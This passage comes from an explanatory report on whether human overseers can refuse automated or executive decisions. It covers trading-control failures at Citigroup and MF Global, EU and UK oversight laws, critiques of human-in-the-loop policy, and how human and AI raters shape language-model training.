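The chief executive's yearly certification, signed that March, had not exposed the problem. It mentioned only "processes" for complying with the rule, when it should have confirmed that the controls complied. Eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar error, and all of them believed that Knight was complying. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

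### Citigroup's London desk, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion.

Two British regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of large financial firms. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader checked the order's size in only one field on the screen. A data feed had failed, so the system multiplied the 58 million units by a price of minus 1 and showed minus 58 million. This was the number the trader expected to see, so they continued with the order.

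A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or click "Override soft warnings", and chose the override. One warning concerned the order's total value, but it was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing data. A final box did show a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

| Control | Who could overrule it | Value of mistaken orders it stopped |
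|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on individual stocks | No trader | $248 billion |
| Soft blocks | The trader, with one click | None |
| Final confirmation | The trader, with one click | None |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | Monitoring staff, who could release the orders | $163 billion |

Another $7 billion failed because data were missing or markets were closed for the holiday. In all, automated controls stopped about 94% of the mistaken order. The algorithm was set to spread the remaining sales over the day, which limited the damage. The trader noticed the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order about 14 minutes after trading began. By then $1.4 billion of shares had been sold, a broad European share index had briefly fallen by just over 4%, and Citigroup had lost $48 million.

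The people whose job was to watch the orders did not stop any of them. The desk responsible was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the order went out. The covering staff did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. They called other desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling, but did not at first connect the fall to Citigroup. A separate monitoring team used software that filtered out most of the relevant alerts. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

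In the regulators' accounts, the monitoring staff either lacked information or had it on screen and didn't recognise what it meant. The FCA also found that the usual monitoring desk was understaffed and one post had been vacant for a year. The regulators describe no overseer who wanted to refuse but was afraid to.

The worst design fault was that Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket of shares. The New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. London had only a $2 billion limit for each stock, so a basket of 349 stocks like this one could have reached nearly $700 billion without breaching it.

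The trader also had too much authority. The person whose order had set off the warnings could dismiss hundreds of them at once, without reading them or asking anyone. Soft blocks can also train people to ignore them. After a smaller error in November 2020, a trader on the same kind of desk explained that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

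Citigroup's auditors had warned in August 2020 that managers in the region did not monitor whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. In the days after the incident, the broker added a $4 billion hard block on baskets in London and cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. The two regulators fined it about £62 million in total.

### The risk officer at MF Global

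At the US broker MF Global, the chief risk officer objected and was overruled, which does not appear to have happened to anyone at Knight or in Citigroup's London office. The chief executive, not an algorithm, came up with the MF Global trades, but the case shows what can happen to someone who opposes a boss determined to take a larger position.

Jon Corzine, a former head of Goldman Sachs and governor of New Jersey, took over the loss-making MF Global in March 2010 and wanted to turn it into an investment bank. That summer the firm began to buy bonds issued by Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain and to use them as collateral for loans that lasted until the bonds matured. It earned the difference between the interest on the bonds and the cost of borrowing, and accounting rules let it book the profit at once. It risked having to hand over more cash as security if the bonds lost value or its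 own credit rating fell.

The House Financial Services Committee's *Staff Report* (2012) describes how the position grew:

| Date | The European position | The chief risk officer, Michael Roseman |
|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | The board approves a limit of $4 billion, up from holdings of $1.5–2 billion | Questions the trades because of the risk of running short of cash. Corzine hires a firm to find a new risk officer |
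| November 2010 | The board raises the limit to $4.75 billion | Has objected to Corzine again. Learns that he will report to the chief operating officer instead of the board |
| January 2011 | | Corzine dismisses him and appoints Michael Stockman |
| October 2011 | Having reached $6.3 billion weeks earlier, the position helps to bring down the firm | |

The new reporting line mattered because the chief operating officer, Bradley Abelow, had worked with Corzine at Goldman Sachs and had been his chief of staff when Corzine was governor. Roseman had never had a veto over the European position. The board set the limit, but he had been able to tell the board directly that it was too high. Corzine ended that direct access two months before removing Roseman from his job.

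MF Global went bankrupt on 31 October 2011 with a $1.6 billion shortfall in customers' money. According to FX Markets' *Report blames Corzine’s strategy for MF Global collapse*, the subcommittee that investigated the collapse blamed the firm's chief executive, Jon Corzine, for an "authoritarian atmosphere" and for sidelining risk managers.

In the firm's defense, the board knew of Roseman's concerns in September and approved the higher limit anyway, which it was entitled to do. Corzine was also replacing people throughout the company. He appointed a new chief financial officer, and MF Global let go of 1,400 of its 3,200 workers under him. Roseman might have lost his job even if he had never objected to a bond. The investigators relied heavily on a timeline from Roseman and a letter from his lawyer, and took the detail about the search firm from a magazine article. They worked for the subcommittee's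 Republican majority, and Corzine had been a Democratic senator.

Corzine also pointed out that the bonds did not lose money. According to CNNMoney's *The risks that killed MF Global* (2012), none came from a country that had defaulted. This is a good answer to the charge that he misjudged the bonds, but Roseman's objection had been about cash. In the final weeks, as trading partners demanded more collateral and clients left, the firm could not find enough money to pay.

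It is not clear that Corzine replaced Roseman with someone weaker. At a hearing in February 2012, one congressman suggested that the firm had swapped Roseman for a "yes man". Stockman replied that he had at first accepted the European trades but had recommended reducing the firm's risk in July 2011. Stockman (2012) testified in writing that, as far as he understood, his responsibilities were largely the same as Roseman's. The job's important loss of standing had come earlier, when its reporting line changed, and Stockman inherited that arrangement.

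If Stockman's account is right, replacing an overseer may get an employer only a few months of agreement, but that can be enough. By July the position was already large, and a new risk officer who first has to learn the business is poorly placed to demand that the chief executive unwind it.

### Do banks with stronger risk officers lose less?

Judging whether risk officers with more standing generally make a difference requires comparing many firms. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) compared large US bank holding companies using an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. The index included facts such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses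 during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

This correlation has at least two other possible explanations. A cautious board may both pay its risk officer well and lend carefully, in which case promoting the risk officer at a reckless bank would change little. Or a firm that has already decided to take more risk may demote the officer who objects. That was the order at MF Global, where the board raised the limit in September 2010 and Roseman lost his direct line to the board in November.

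The index also measures rank and pay, which are only signs of real authority. A well-paid risk officer may never have stopped a bad deal. Still, the result comes from many banks over 16 years, and it fits the idea that a risk officer's standing helps keep a bank out of trouble.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

Recent reviews suggest that some trading firms are still unsure who is responsible for their controls. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), published in August, covered firms that trade with their own money. It looked at ten firms, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), so the results do not show how common each problem is across the industry.

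The law firm summary Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* notes that firms sometimes poorly defined who owned pre-trade and post-trade controls. If nobody clearly owns a limit, a trader who wants to raise it may not know whom to ask, and nobody may notice that it is out of date. Technical knowledge among compliance staff also varied, according to Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*. Staff who do not understand an algorithm can hardly use their authority to challenge the people who run it. The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had asked two firms for attestations, which are formal assurances that a firm will fix a problem.

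EU supervisors examined pre-trade controls in 2024. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* describes this as a response to the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which happened while mistaken orders from Citigroup were being executed. In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) followed up with a briefing for national supervisors on pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing. It also touches on the growing use of AI in trading. The briefing is not binding, but CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

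ESMA has clarified that trading counts as algorithmic if a computer determines any individual parameter of an order, such as its price or timing, even if people intervene in the process, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. A firm therefore can't escape the rules on limits and kill switches by having an employee approve whatever the algorithm proposes.

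### When a hard limit strengthens a veto

A person who could lose their job for refusing an order may feel pressure to approve it. A hard block avoids this problem because it rejects orders automatically. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders without anyone having to refuse a trader. A person would have had seconds to decide, and might have hesitated to hold up a colleague's order on a busy morning.

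However, the pressure shifts to whoever can change the limit. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders at Citigroup changed the maximum order value in a system for quoting prices to clients about 985 times without the approval that bank policy required. The PRA reports that they did not know they needed it. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, so the traders were not systematically trying to escape it. But a hard block that a trader can edit at will is in effect a soft block, because the trader can raise the limit and then send the order.

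Limits can also weaken without anyone intending it. Citigroup's trading system suspended a stock if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile, the desk that monitored client orders raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. This was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it for more than two years. On 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight of the mistaken orders, and the regulators concluded that it would have caught more at 5%.

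A software fault can remove a limit altogether. In January 2021 Citigroup's technology staff switched off a check that duplicated another one, and a bug disabled several other controls with it, including one against repeated orders. Nobody noticed for four months, whereas colleagues would soon have noticed if a human reviewer had stopped coming to work. Then the system began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second, and it had sent more than a million by the time staff stopped it. The exchange spotted the problem before Citigroup's monitoring staff, who saw no alert because the control that should have produced one was off.

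An automated veto needs some of the same protection as a human one. The people it restrains must not be able to change it, someone else must approve and record every change, and the firm must regularly test that it still works. RTS 6 provides some of this protection. A firm may override its limits to send a blocked order, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after risk management has checked it and a designated person has authorised it. But the firm chooses that person, and an executive who can replace them may still be able to get the exception.

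Hard limits work best when a mistake looks nothing like normal business. Citigroup's order was more than 7,000 times larger than the trader intended and 111 times New York's $4 billion limit, so a block at that level would have caught it without stopping ordinary trades. MF Global was choosing between a position of $4 billion and one of $4.75 billion. Whether it could survive the larger one depended on its credit rating, lenders and clients, which no simple limit on order size could have taken into account.

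If MF Global had built its board's $4 billion limit into its trading software, Corzine could not have exceeded it, but the board could still have raised it, as it did on 8 November 2010.

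## Do human-in-the-loop laws protect the human?

EU trading rules require firms to give compliance staff the authority to challenge whoever runs an algorithm, but an executive can still replace staff who use that authority. General laws on automated decisions require a person somewhere in the process, and some require that person to have authority, but few limit what an employer may do to someone who uses it.

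Two European laws protect the human overseer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects data protection officers, who advise an organisation on its use of personal data and monitor whether it obeys the law. The Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) protects people who oversee the software that companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use to manage workers. The table compares these protections with the EU's AI Act, a separate article of the GDPR, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

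| Law | What the person must be able to do | Protection from dismissal or penalty | Can software do the job instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understand the system, override its output and stop it | None for overriding | No, but people need not check every output |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Have a real influence on the decision | None | Yes, in three cases, usually with human review on request |
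| DSA, Article 20(6) | Supervise decisions on users' complaints | None | Only under the supervision of qualified staff |
| UK Act of 2025 | Be meaningfully involved in the decision | None | Yes, with safeguards and tighter limits for sensitive data |
| GDPR, Article 38(3) | Advise and monitor, without a veto | Yes, for doing the job | No, but an outside contractor can do it |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Override automated decisions | Yes, for doing the job | Not when suspending or dismissing a worker |

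### Authority without job security in the AI Act

The AI Act splits responsibility for oversight between the company that develops a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias, though knowing about the bias does not eliminate it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them.

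None of these duties apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

If the profiling tool in the Polish job centres had counted as a high-risk AI system, a manager who banned overrides would have breached Article 26, because the advisers would no longer have had the authority it requires. But a manager who allowed overrides and then moved the most frequent overriders to other work might have complied, as long as their successors were trained and had the same formal authority. Article 26 also preserves the employer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it puts oversight into practice. That freedom gives an overseer little basis for claiming a right to a particular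 post, though it does not permit the employer to punish anyone.

The EU's whistleblower rules may give an overseer some help, because the AI Act extends them to people who report breaches of the Act. They could cover an adviser who told the authorities about a ban on overrides, but they would not cover one who only overrode a profile, because an override is not a report of a breach.

When software identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 usually requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer independently refuses 10% of doubtful matches, together they will block 19%, compared with 10% for a single reviewer. The benefit shrinks if both report to a manager who wants matches confirmed, because both face the same pressure.

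### When does a human's involvement count?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person put their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

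Under 2018 guidelines from EU data protection authorities, a company cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case from drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

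Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

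SCHUFA had pointed to the bank's formal authority, but the Court of Justice looked for what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. This gives lenders some reason to let staff disagree with scores, because a score that staff often set aside is less likely to count as the decision. But if a deferential loan officer's approval no longer keeps a decision outside Article 22, a lender might instead rely on one of the exceptions, cut most of its loan officers and keep a few people to answer complaints. Article 22 gives rights to rejected applicants but not to loan officers who lose their jobs for overriding a score.

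The UK's 2025 Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. The Act relaxes the restrictions on fully automated decisions unless they use sensitive data, such as health records, but people can still ask for human intervention. Instead of keeping a reviewer who refuses too much, a UK employer can therefore often lawfully automate the decision and have someone look only at the cases that people contest.

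Article 20(6) of the DSA requires platforms to decide users' complaints about decisions such as the removal of a post or the closure of an account "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means. Meta would clearly comply if people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, as it promised in one of its two descriptions. If they only "play a key role", Meta might still comply, depending on whether supervision requires qualified staff to look at each complaint. One of the DSA's recitals, which guide its interpretation but are not binding by themselves, mentions "human review" where a platform uses automated means.

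Under the DSA, the largest platforms cannot remove their head of compliance without the approval of their management body, usually the board. The moderators who handle complaints have no equivalent protection. Similarly, the FTC's order protected Facebook's compliance officers but not the staff who reviewed individual products.

### The data protection officer

Under Article 38(3) of the GDPR, an employer may not dismiss or penalise a data protection officer for doing the job, or instruct the officer on how to do it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities extend the ban on penalties to blocking a promotion, or even threatening a penalty, because of the officer's work. Threats are important to cover because an officer who expects a penalty can start doing what the employer wants before any penalty is imposed.

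Two rulings of the Court of Justice show the limits of this protection. Leistritz, a German company, appointed a data protection officer in early 2018 and dismissed them that July, saying it was outsourcing the work as part of a reorganisation. German law allows such a dismissal only for just cause, and the lower courts held that a reorganisation was not one. In June 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that German law could protect officers more than the GDPR does, even against dismissals unrelated to how they did the job, as long as employers can still remove officers who lack the necessary skills or fail to carry out their duties.

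The stronger protection in that case therefore came from German law. The GDPR only bars dismissing an officer for doing the job, so in a country without a rule like Germany's, one whose work was outsourced would need to show that the outsourcing was a pretext.

X-FAB Dresden removed a data protection officer who also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. In February 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data protection officers have a conflict of interest if their other duties include deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. Germany's Federal Labour Court then found that the two posts were generally incompatible and upheld the removal. So the officer's legal protection still allows an organisation to replace someone who cannot do the job independently.

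Data protection officers are much better protected from removal than most overseers, but they have no veto. An officer can advise that a hiring algorithm is unlawful, and the company can use it anyway. Employers may more readily accept protection from removal when the protected person can only advise.

### Who is protected at a platform company?

The Platform Work Directive comes closer to protecting a veto. Article 10(2) requires platforms to provide "sufficient human resources" for oversight and to give overseers the authority to override automated decisions. Overseers have "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they exercise their functions. Under Article 10(5), a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract.

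The two provisions do not necessarily cover the same person. An overseer under Article 10(2) might study how the software assigns deliveries and correct its mistakes. A different employee might decide whether to close a courier's account, and a third, the Article 11 contact person, might explain that decision to the courier. The directive requires the contact person to have competence, training and authority but does not expressly protect them from dismissal. Article 10(5) requires only that the person who decides on account closures be human. A platform could avoid this problem by giving those decisions to its protected overseers. If it kept the jobs separate, the person with the clearest power to refuse could have the least protection.

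Under Article 10(5), a person must decide to close an account before it can be closed, much as a risk reviewer at Meta once had to approve a product before it could launch. For most other decisions, the software can act first. Wray (2026) reports in *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for trade unions, that the European Commission's expert group reads Article 10 as requiring "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which people monitor the system and intervene where necessary but do not have to approve every decision. The group also suggests that platforms could use representative samples for the evaluation they must carry out at least every two years. If the software cuts a courier's pay on Monday and an overseer notices on Thursday, the overseer can reverse the cut, but only after it has taken effect.

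### Proving why someone lost their job

An overseer who sues after a dismissal may have trouble proving the reason for it. Article 23 eases the burden of proof for drivers, couriers and other platform workers. If they establish facts suggesting that a platform dismissed them for using their rights under the directive, the platform generally has to prove that it had other grounds. Article 23 does not mention the office staff who oversee the algorithm, so they may have to prove the employer's motive unless national law also eases their burden of proof.

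A rough calculation suggests that weak legal protection could make a difference at an employer that sometimes punishes refusals, but hardly any at one that nearly always does. In the earlier example based on Maskin and Tirole's model, 95% of overseers who approved kept their jobs, compared with 55% of those who refused, and an overseer pandered if the gap was more than 37 percentage points. If courts reinstated one in fifteen of the people dismissed for refusing, the gap would fall from 40 points to 37, just enough to stop the pandering. But if only 20% of refusers kept their jobs without the courts' help, courts would have to reinstate almost half of those dismissed. The calculation ignores legal fees and months without pay, so real overseers would need a higher chance of reinstatement.

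Penalties for the company could also help protect overseers. Data protection authorities can enforce Article 10 as far as it concerns data protection, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Whether punishing an overseer is a data protection matter or purely an employment matter is open to argument. If it is purely an employment matter, the penalty depends on each country's own law.

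### Which countries met the deadline?

EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only four did so, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) had counted three, leaving out Lithuania, in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. They also found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

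Haász reports that about ten of the others had finished consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met parts of the directive. Malta and Cyprus have laws on whether platform workers count as employees, but such laws don't by themselves protect the people who oversee the software. Latvia has drafted a separate Platform Work Act, according to Eurofound's *Latvia*. France's labour minister said in September that his country would miss the deadline. Eurofound (2026) reports that in the same month, the chamber representing Germany's states passed a resolution asking the federal government for a bill.

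The delay matters because an EU directive does not directly bind private employers. If a private platform in Germany fires an overseer for overriding its software, the overseer cannot rely on Article 10(2) against the company until Germany passes a law. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can also take governments to court, but that tends to be slow. In 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting the EU's whistleblower rules, as Simet and Bacciarelli note.

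Italy adopted the directive through Legislative Decree 208/2026, in force since 2 December, according to Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all’algoritmo* (2026). The Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante recepimento della direttiva (UE) 2024/2831* (2026) contains the government's July draft. Parliamentary committees and the data protection authority still had to comment on that draft, so the final decree may differ.

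The draft added autonomy to the directive's wording by requiring platforms to give overseers "authority and autonomy" to refuse or change automated decisions. Overseers could go to court if a platform dismissed or punished them for doing their job, and labour inspectors could fine the platform. A suspension or dismissal would be void if no human had decided on it. This rule is close to a hard block in law, because a platform could not make an automated dismissal valid by paying a fine. But a decision made by a frightened employee would still be valid.

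The draft set small fines: a platform that failed to provide enough competent overseers with real authority would pay between €2,000 and €12,000, or twice that if more than fifty workers were involved. A large delivery company could easily save more by letting a faulty algorithm run for another week. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems. A fine that large gives a company a much stronger reason to put a person with real authority in charge. The Italian draft preserved the data protection authority's powers, so larger fines remained possible in Italy too.

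The draft also contained a possible loophole. A platform using an AI system that the AI Act classes as high-risk would meet its duty to provide capable overseers by adopting the oversight measures in Article 14 of that Act. Article 14 mainly covers how developers design a system, not how employers treat the people who use it. The right to sue over retaliation was in a separate paragraph and would apparently still have applied.

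### Can an employer abolish or narrow the job?

Neither the GDPR nor the Platform Work Directive guarantees that a particular overseer's post will continue. Public authorities and many companies that monitor people on a large scale must have a data protection officer, so they can't abolish the role. But the GDPR lets them give it to an outside contractor, which is what Leistritz wanted to do. A platform must also have some overseers, but the directive sets no minimum number and has no rule on redundancies.

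Redundancies can therefore produce the selection effect described earlier. Suppose a platform has ten strict overseers who refuse 10% of cases and ten lenient ones who refuse 2%, as before, and keeps only the twelve who close the most cases per day. If the lenient ones are faster, only two strict overseers will stay, and the team's override rate will fall from 6% to 3.3%. The eight who lost their jobs could argue that ranking people by speed penalised them for doing their job, since Article 10(2) also covers "other adverse treatment". The platform would answer that it needed to save money and applied the same measure to everyone.

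It is harder for an employer to justify narrowing the job of a data protection officer. The GDPR requires organisations to involve the officer properly and in good time in all matters concerning personal data, and to provide the resources and access the officer needs. A company that stopped consulting the officer on AI projects that use personal data would be in breach, even if the officer kept the title and salary.

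Platform overseers have weaker protection against being bypassed. A platform that took away their power to override would breach Article 10(2). It could probably still change which decisions the software flags for them, or have them sample more routine deliveries and fewer disputes over pay, as long as the oversight remained "effective", a term the directive doesn't define.

Workers' representatives may notice such changes. Platforms must consult them before substantially changing automated systems, involve them in regular evaluations of the systems' effects, and send them the results. If the number of overturned pay decisions suddenly dropped, a union could ask whether the software had improved or the overseers had stopped seeing the disputes. The union could not restore the old arrangement by itself, but the overseer would no longer be the only one in a position to object.

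### Is human oversight the wrong safeguard?

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that better job security would achieve little if people cannot oversee algorithms. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and manuals for risk-scoring tools. Twenty of them, all passed or proposed legislation, restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others emphasise the official's discretion or require "meaningful" human input.

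Green first argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies require, partly because people rely too much on algorithmic advice. The policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and those that discuss the evidence mostly express doubts about it.

The second criticism follows from the first. If human overseers cannot catch an algorithm's errors, a law that allows the algorithm on condition of human oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable. Agencies and software vendors can then blame the case worker who approved the output. Replaceable overseers are especially easy to blame, because the agency can dismiss them after a scandal and keep the software.

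Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, rather than having governments let algorithms decide alone or never use them. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency would then publish this justification and could not use the algorithm until it had passed a democratic public review. If the system violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should reject it even with a human in the loop.

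A review before adoption would move the most important power of refusal from a case worker to the public, whom an agency head cannot replace. The public could also refuse before the agency has spent years building its work around the software. But the review cannot correct an individual score that turns out to be wrong two years later, so somebody still needs the authority to do that.

The evidence in such a review would also have to reflect staff's actual working conditions. An agency might test its tool on case workers who know that nobody will penalise them for disagreeing with it, and find that they catch 80% of its errors. If the agency later sets targets like the ones STAT reported at naviHealth, the same people may catch far fewer. Green's proposal would be stronger if agencies had to disclose how they evaluate overseers and who can dismiss them, and seek approval again when either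 changes.

### Replies to Green

Some of the evidence is less bleak than Green's conclusion. Green's 41 documents include material on the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, where De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow scores that a technical fault had made wrong. The screeners were employees handling real reports, and they had information that the algorithm lacked. One county cannot outweigh a large body of research, but the finding suggests that the result of oversight depends on what the overseer can see and do.

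In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), Goldenfein makes the related complaint that empirical studies try to generalise from "highly stylised experiments and simulations". Goldenfein accepts that these studies consistently find that oversight doesn't improve a system's performance, and also doubts that it gives people control over automation or assigns responsibility fairly, so the paper doesn't defend current law.

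Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several others, including treating the affected person with dignity, slowing a process down and giving someone responsibility for the outcome. A claimant may value being able to explain their situation to a person even if that person rarely changes the decision. This answers Green only if the agency is honest about the person's role, because an official who listens but can't change anything makes the claimant wrongly believe they have a remedy.

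Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of AI*, largely agrees with Green about the evidence but would keep human overseers. Because overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, Laux proposes designing institutions on the assumption that they will fail, using principles from democratic government such as collective decisions, limited mandates and transparency. Laux also distinguishes oversight in which a human must make the decision from oversight in which a human corrects it afterwards. Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive is an example of the first kind, and most oversight under Article 10(2) is closer to the second.

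Green's criticism is most convincing for laws that allow an otherwise forbidden system if a human is involved. It applies less to the AI Act, which also sets requirements for the data, accuracy and risk management of high-risk systems. The criticism does not settle whether to protect overseers' jobs, because that depends on why they let errors through.

### Decision-makers, operators and supply-chain inputs

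Goldenfein proposes distinguishing between kinds of human oversight, according to whether the law requires a human as a "final decision-maker", a "system operator" or a "supply chain input". Each role has a different relationship to the organisation that controls the automation. The paper describes oversight as a tool managers use to balance legal compliance, efficiency and liability.

Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive requires a human to make the final decision to close a courier's account. The employer cannot give this decision to software, so the easiest way to get more approvals is to appoint someone more compliant. Protecting the decision-maker from dismissal would be most useful where the law requires a human decision, but Article 10(5) provides no such protection.

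Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly about a system operator, who watches the software and intervenes when something goes wrong. An employer that wants fewer interventions can keep the operator and change the alerts, the workload or the instructions. Job security does little to prevent this. The operator would need a right to see certain cases, or someone outside the company would need to check what the alerts leave out.

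The outsourced Facebook moderators in Nairobi were plausibly a supply-chain input, since Meta bought their judgements as part of a service and could move the contract elsewhere. A law that only protects employees from dismissal is of limited use to them. The Platform Work Directive might help, because it protects the people whom a platform assigns to oversight from dismissal "or its equivalent". If a platform cancelled an outsourcing contract because the contractor's staff overrode too many decisions, a court could decide that this was equivalent to dismissing them. It could also decide that the directive protects only the platform's own employees, which would let platforms avoid the protection by outsourcing oversight from the start.

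## Who can say no inside AI development, from data labelling to release?

AI companies also buy human judgement from contractors. Before a chatbot reaches the public, outsourced workers may have compared thousands of its answers and marked the ones they prefer. Once the model is finished, a few directors can stop its release. Most of the people who work on it between these stages can object but cannot block anything, and those who can block something usually answer to whoever wants the work to continue.

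### How a rater's opinion becomes a training signal

The best-documented early example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train it. The contractors wrote sample answers for the system to imitate, then ranked four to nine of the system's answers to the same prompt. Each ranking produced between six and 36 comparisons between pairs of answers.

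OpenAI trained a second system, called a reward model, to predict these comparisons. It gives each answer a score *s*, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + exp(*s*(B) − *s*(A)))

The probability is 50% if the two scores are equal, and it rises as A's score increases relative to the other. OpenAI then adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

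A rater who thinks an answer is dangerous can lower its score a little, but cannot stop the answer or the model from being released. Raters have influence as a group, so it matters a great deal who is hired. OpenAI compared candidates' rankings and sensitive-content flags with those of its own researchers, and used 75% agreement as a rough cut-off.

A company needs some test like this, because raters who misread the instructions produce useless data. But the test can also filter out dissenters before anyone starts work. Suppose 70 of 100 candidates prefer a cautious answer and 30 prefer a blunt one. A reward model that fitted their choices exactly would score the cautious answer 0.85 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 70/30. If the test removes 20 of the 30 dissenters, the gap more than doubles to 1.95, the logarithm of 70/10.

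This may not have harmed InstructGPT much. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters who had not taken the screening test liked its answers about as much as the screened raters did. But both groups came from the same suppliers, so they may have had similar outlooks. Even the screened raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and to save money OpenAI had a single contractor judge most of the comparisons, so nobody would have known if that contractor was in the minority.

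### From human raters to AI feedback

Later in 2022 Anthropic published a way to do part of this work without raters. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues gave a model two answers and a principle from a short list, and asked it which answer fitted the principle better. They used the model's choices in place of human judgements about harmfulness, but kept human judgements about helpfulness.

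Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) then compared training on AI feedback with training on human feedback at Google, in *RLAIF*. People preferred the AI-feedback system's summaries to a baseline system's 71% of the time, and the human-feedback system's 73% of the time, a difference too small to matter. AI companies now use models to grade much of their training, and software can often check answers directly on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The companies still pay experts for judgements that models get wrong.

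When an AI grader replaces the contractors who rate a model's answers, authority moves to the few people who write the grader's instructions. A company that wanted its contractors to tolerate ruder answers would have to retrain them and might meet some resistance. With an AI grader, it can rewrite a paragraph of the instructions and regrade the whole batch.

### The dispute over Google's raters

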